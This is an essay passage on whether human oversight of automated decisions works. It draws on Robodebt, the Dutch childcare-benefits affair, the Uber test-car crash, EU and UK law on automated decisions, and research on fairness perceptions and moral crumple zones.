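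The older reviews were safer than Robodebt because officers could look for better evidence before they raised a debt. This partly supports a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, who summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But the scheme itself began with a manual phase, and an officer who has to accept averaged income as proof will produce the same false debts as the software, only more slowly. Averaging was also unlawful as the scheme used it, and careful checking by junior staff could not have changed that.

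The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain the process in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Neither of its two recommendations on automation would require an official to approve every decision.

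In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle. New law has been slower. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) responds to a consultation on whether safeguards should vary with risk and which decisions to exempt, questions that were still open 18 months after the inquiry.

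### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials received no information about why a score was high.

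That makes the review very hard to do well. Officials who find nothing wrong can't tell whether the family is honest or whether they themselves missed something the model detected. They also can't see that nationality contributed to the score, so they have no reason to discount the score.

The authority did not have to decide within seconds, and many families waited far too long for a decision. The Dutch National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) examined 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped in 2014. It criticised the harsh treatment of the families and the delays in handling their objections.

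Officials also had little freedom to be lenient, even when they realised that a parent had made a small, innocent mistake. If parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the authority usually demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for a few hundred could therefore owe all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

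The model was only one part of the affair. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare. In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. A better explanation of each risk score would have helped officials question the flags, but it would not have let them reduce a demand for repayment.

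### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, so she was *on* the loop. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes the sequence of events.

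| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, bringing her into an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency, then holds back braking for one second without an alert |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
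| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

Nothing blocked the driver's view, and the streetlights were bright enough to show the woman. The driver could brake or steer at any time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash. The driver was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down.

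Uber's design still depended heavily on her. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms while giving the driver time to act, but the car didn't tell her that the second had begun. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within the software's braking limit after that second, it would only slow down gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

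About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Supervisors could have checked recordings from a driver-facing camera, but they rarely did. The NTSB calls the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That description is a little generous, because she had started a video against company policy, and the investigators also describe an earlier 26.5-second look away from the road as deliberate. But she had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and a company that relies on one person to watch a machine that usually works should expect attention to lapse.

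Uber brought back the second person when testing resumed. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alert both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

These three cases can show how oversight fails, but not how often, because inquiries include almost none of the errors that people catch. Nobody opens an inquiry when an official dismisses a bad risk flag. An Uber driver who swerved away from an oncoming car appears in the NTSB's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents only because the test car then hit a parked one. A successful takeover might have left no record except a tap on the "Critical" icon on the car's tablet.

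### What the law requires

European data-protection law gives rights to people affected by automated decisions, while the EU AI Act imposes duties on the companies that build and use certain systems.

| Law | When the rule applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects | Bans the decision unless a contract needs it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents; safeguards include a right to human intervention and to contest the result |
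| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A system is "high-risk", as many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits are | The design must let people understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | Allows most such decisions, provided the person can learn of the decision, comment, get human intervention and contest it |

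The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid. Wilson and colleagues warn that most systems involve a person somewhere, so the people affected by those systems could be left without protection. They make a similar point about a draft EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, which did not cover systems in which a human played a role and so gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

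The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the software's result.

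It is less clear how much influence counts as "strongly". A bank's staff may often agree with the scores without copying them, as radiologists may with their tools. So a regulator would need to know what staff looked at, and what they did when other evidence contradicted the score.

The UK statute includes this question in its test. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. A clerk who signs without reading would clearly not be meaningfully involved. The Dutch officials are a harder case, because they studied the file but didn't know why the model had flagged it. The Act lets ministers add detail through regulations. It also relaxes the consequences of failing the test by letting organisations automate most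 significant decisions if they provide the safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Developers of high-risk systems must give overseers what they need to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. But knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it, and a company might claim to have met this duty by adding a line to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty is hard to enforce and that placing it on the developer misses causes in the workplace, such as time pressure. A separate article does require organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

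The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would accept 10% of false matches, both would accept 1% if their errors were independent, but 5% if half of the false matches that fooled the first person also fooled the second. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it considers it disproportionate, and these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

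None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until the duties apply, there can be no record of how companies comply with Article 14 or how regulators enforce it.

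### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to overrule the software, and others ask for human input to be "meaningful". He argues that they all rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues) that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

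Part of his objection is that a rule telling people to correct wrong recommendations will achieve little if they often can't recognise them. He also argues that the rule makes matters worse by legitimising bad software. A legislature might never let a flawed risk score alone decide who is jailed, but might accept it as "advice" to a judge. If the judge then follows the advice, the legislature has approved what it would otherwise have refused, and the agency can blame the judge for the mistakes.

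The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms is more mixed than this suggests. An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre supports Green, since professionals followed discriminatory recommendations about as often as fair ones. But child-welfare workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores, and a minority of bail judges beat the algorithm they overrode. People can sometimes oversee an algorithm, so whether a law that assumes they can will work depends on the details of each workplace.

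Green proposes instead that an agency first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that research supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public could then review the agency's case, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the software. In the Dutch affair, reviewers would have asked, before any family lost its benefits, what an official could achieve with an unexplained risk score.

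One difficulty with Green's proposal is that good evidence often comes only from using a system. Randomised trials can provide that evidence, as the Swedish screening trial and the Dane County bail trial did, but a small agency may not be able to afford one. A more serious worry is that the rule tests only the new arrangement. Officials who decide without software also make mistakes and can discriminate, and nobody asks them for evidence before they carry on. A fair version of the proposal would compare the algorithm and its overseers with the existing process, instead of expecting them to be free of error.

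### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control over what the machine did. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the human shields the system from blame. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed operator error more than the confusing systems the operators had to manage.

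The driver in the Uber crash was also held more responsible than the company. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal fault, named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

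The example is imperfect, though, because the driver could have prevented the death. Elish's idea applies better to someone who pays attention and still has no real chance. If the driver had been watching the road and the woman who died had stepped out from behind a parked van 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have held back its brakes without alerting the driver, who would still have been legally in charge. A Dutch official who received a flag with no explanation was in a similar position, as is a developer approving an agent's hundredth request of the day.

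A crumple zone can also make a system less safe over time. An organisation that can blame each accident on a careless employee has less reason to fix the design, so the next employee faces the same problem.

### Appeals, reasons and a responsible person

Supporters of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to know why, to answer any accusation, and to have a person who must deal with that answer. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a legal right to challenge automated decisions for similar reasons.

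Accuracy experiments mostly don't measure this, because they cover only the first decision. Suppose two welfare offices each wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 claims. One gives reasons and a named official to contact, and 30 of the 50 claimants get the mistake corrected. The other sends a standard letter, and only five do. Such an experiment would rate the offices equally, although the first leaves 20 people without money they are owed and the second leaves 45.

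This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify every form of involvement. Officials can't explain a decision if they don't know the reasons for it, and their signature doesn't help a claimant if they can't change the decision. People can also sometimes provide these benefits without approving each case beforehand. The Royal Commission's recommendations and the GDPR's right to human intervention both allow for review afterwards. In a February 2025 case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them.

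Appeals have limits too. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled against averaged debts in individual cases. The department did not appeal these rulings, yet it continued the scheme for more than two years. First-instance rulings were not routinely published, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended publishing significant rulings and alerting senior officials to them. Someone has to be able to act on a pattern of rulings as well as on a single case. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about US agencies, similarly argues that a reviewer may lack the information, time or support to challenge a system, so an agency also needs someone with the power to suspend it.

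### Whether people find human decisions fairer

People generally prefer a human to have the final say. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, gave participants short descriptions of decisions and varied who made the final choice. Participants rated a human decision made after an algorithm's recommendation as fairer than a decision by the algorithm alone, and as fair as one made mainly by a person. On this evidence, an organisation can automate much of the work without losing public approval, as long as a person makes the final decision.

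The preference depends on the task. In an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018), *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, people thought algorithms and human managers were about equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules. They thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, which they saw as needing human skills.

The preference for human decision-makers may also be partly a preference for being heard. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. Participants seemed to prefer a human largely because they believed the human would be more accurate and thorough, a belief that can be tested and could be wrong.

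Surveys of general attitudes suggest that people also want protection that comes from outside the organisation. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of UK respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. This figure doesn't measure support for human reviewers, since someone can want strict rules and be content for software to make routine decisions under them.

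Answers like these are direct evidence about legitimacy, which is a real reason to involve people, but poor evidence about accuracy or even fair treatment. Most participants were judging an imaginary case and had nothing to lose. They also had to guess what the human reviewer did, and many probably pictured someone who would read the file carefully. Researchers would learn more by telling some participants that the reviewer has 15 seconds per case and accepts nearly every recommendation, then measuring how much of the preference for a human remains.
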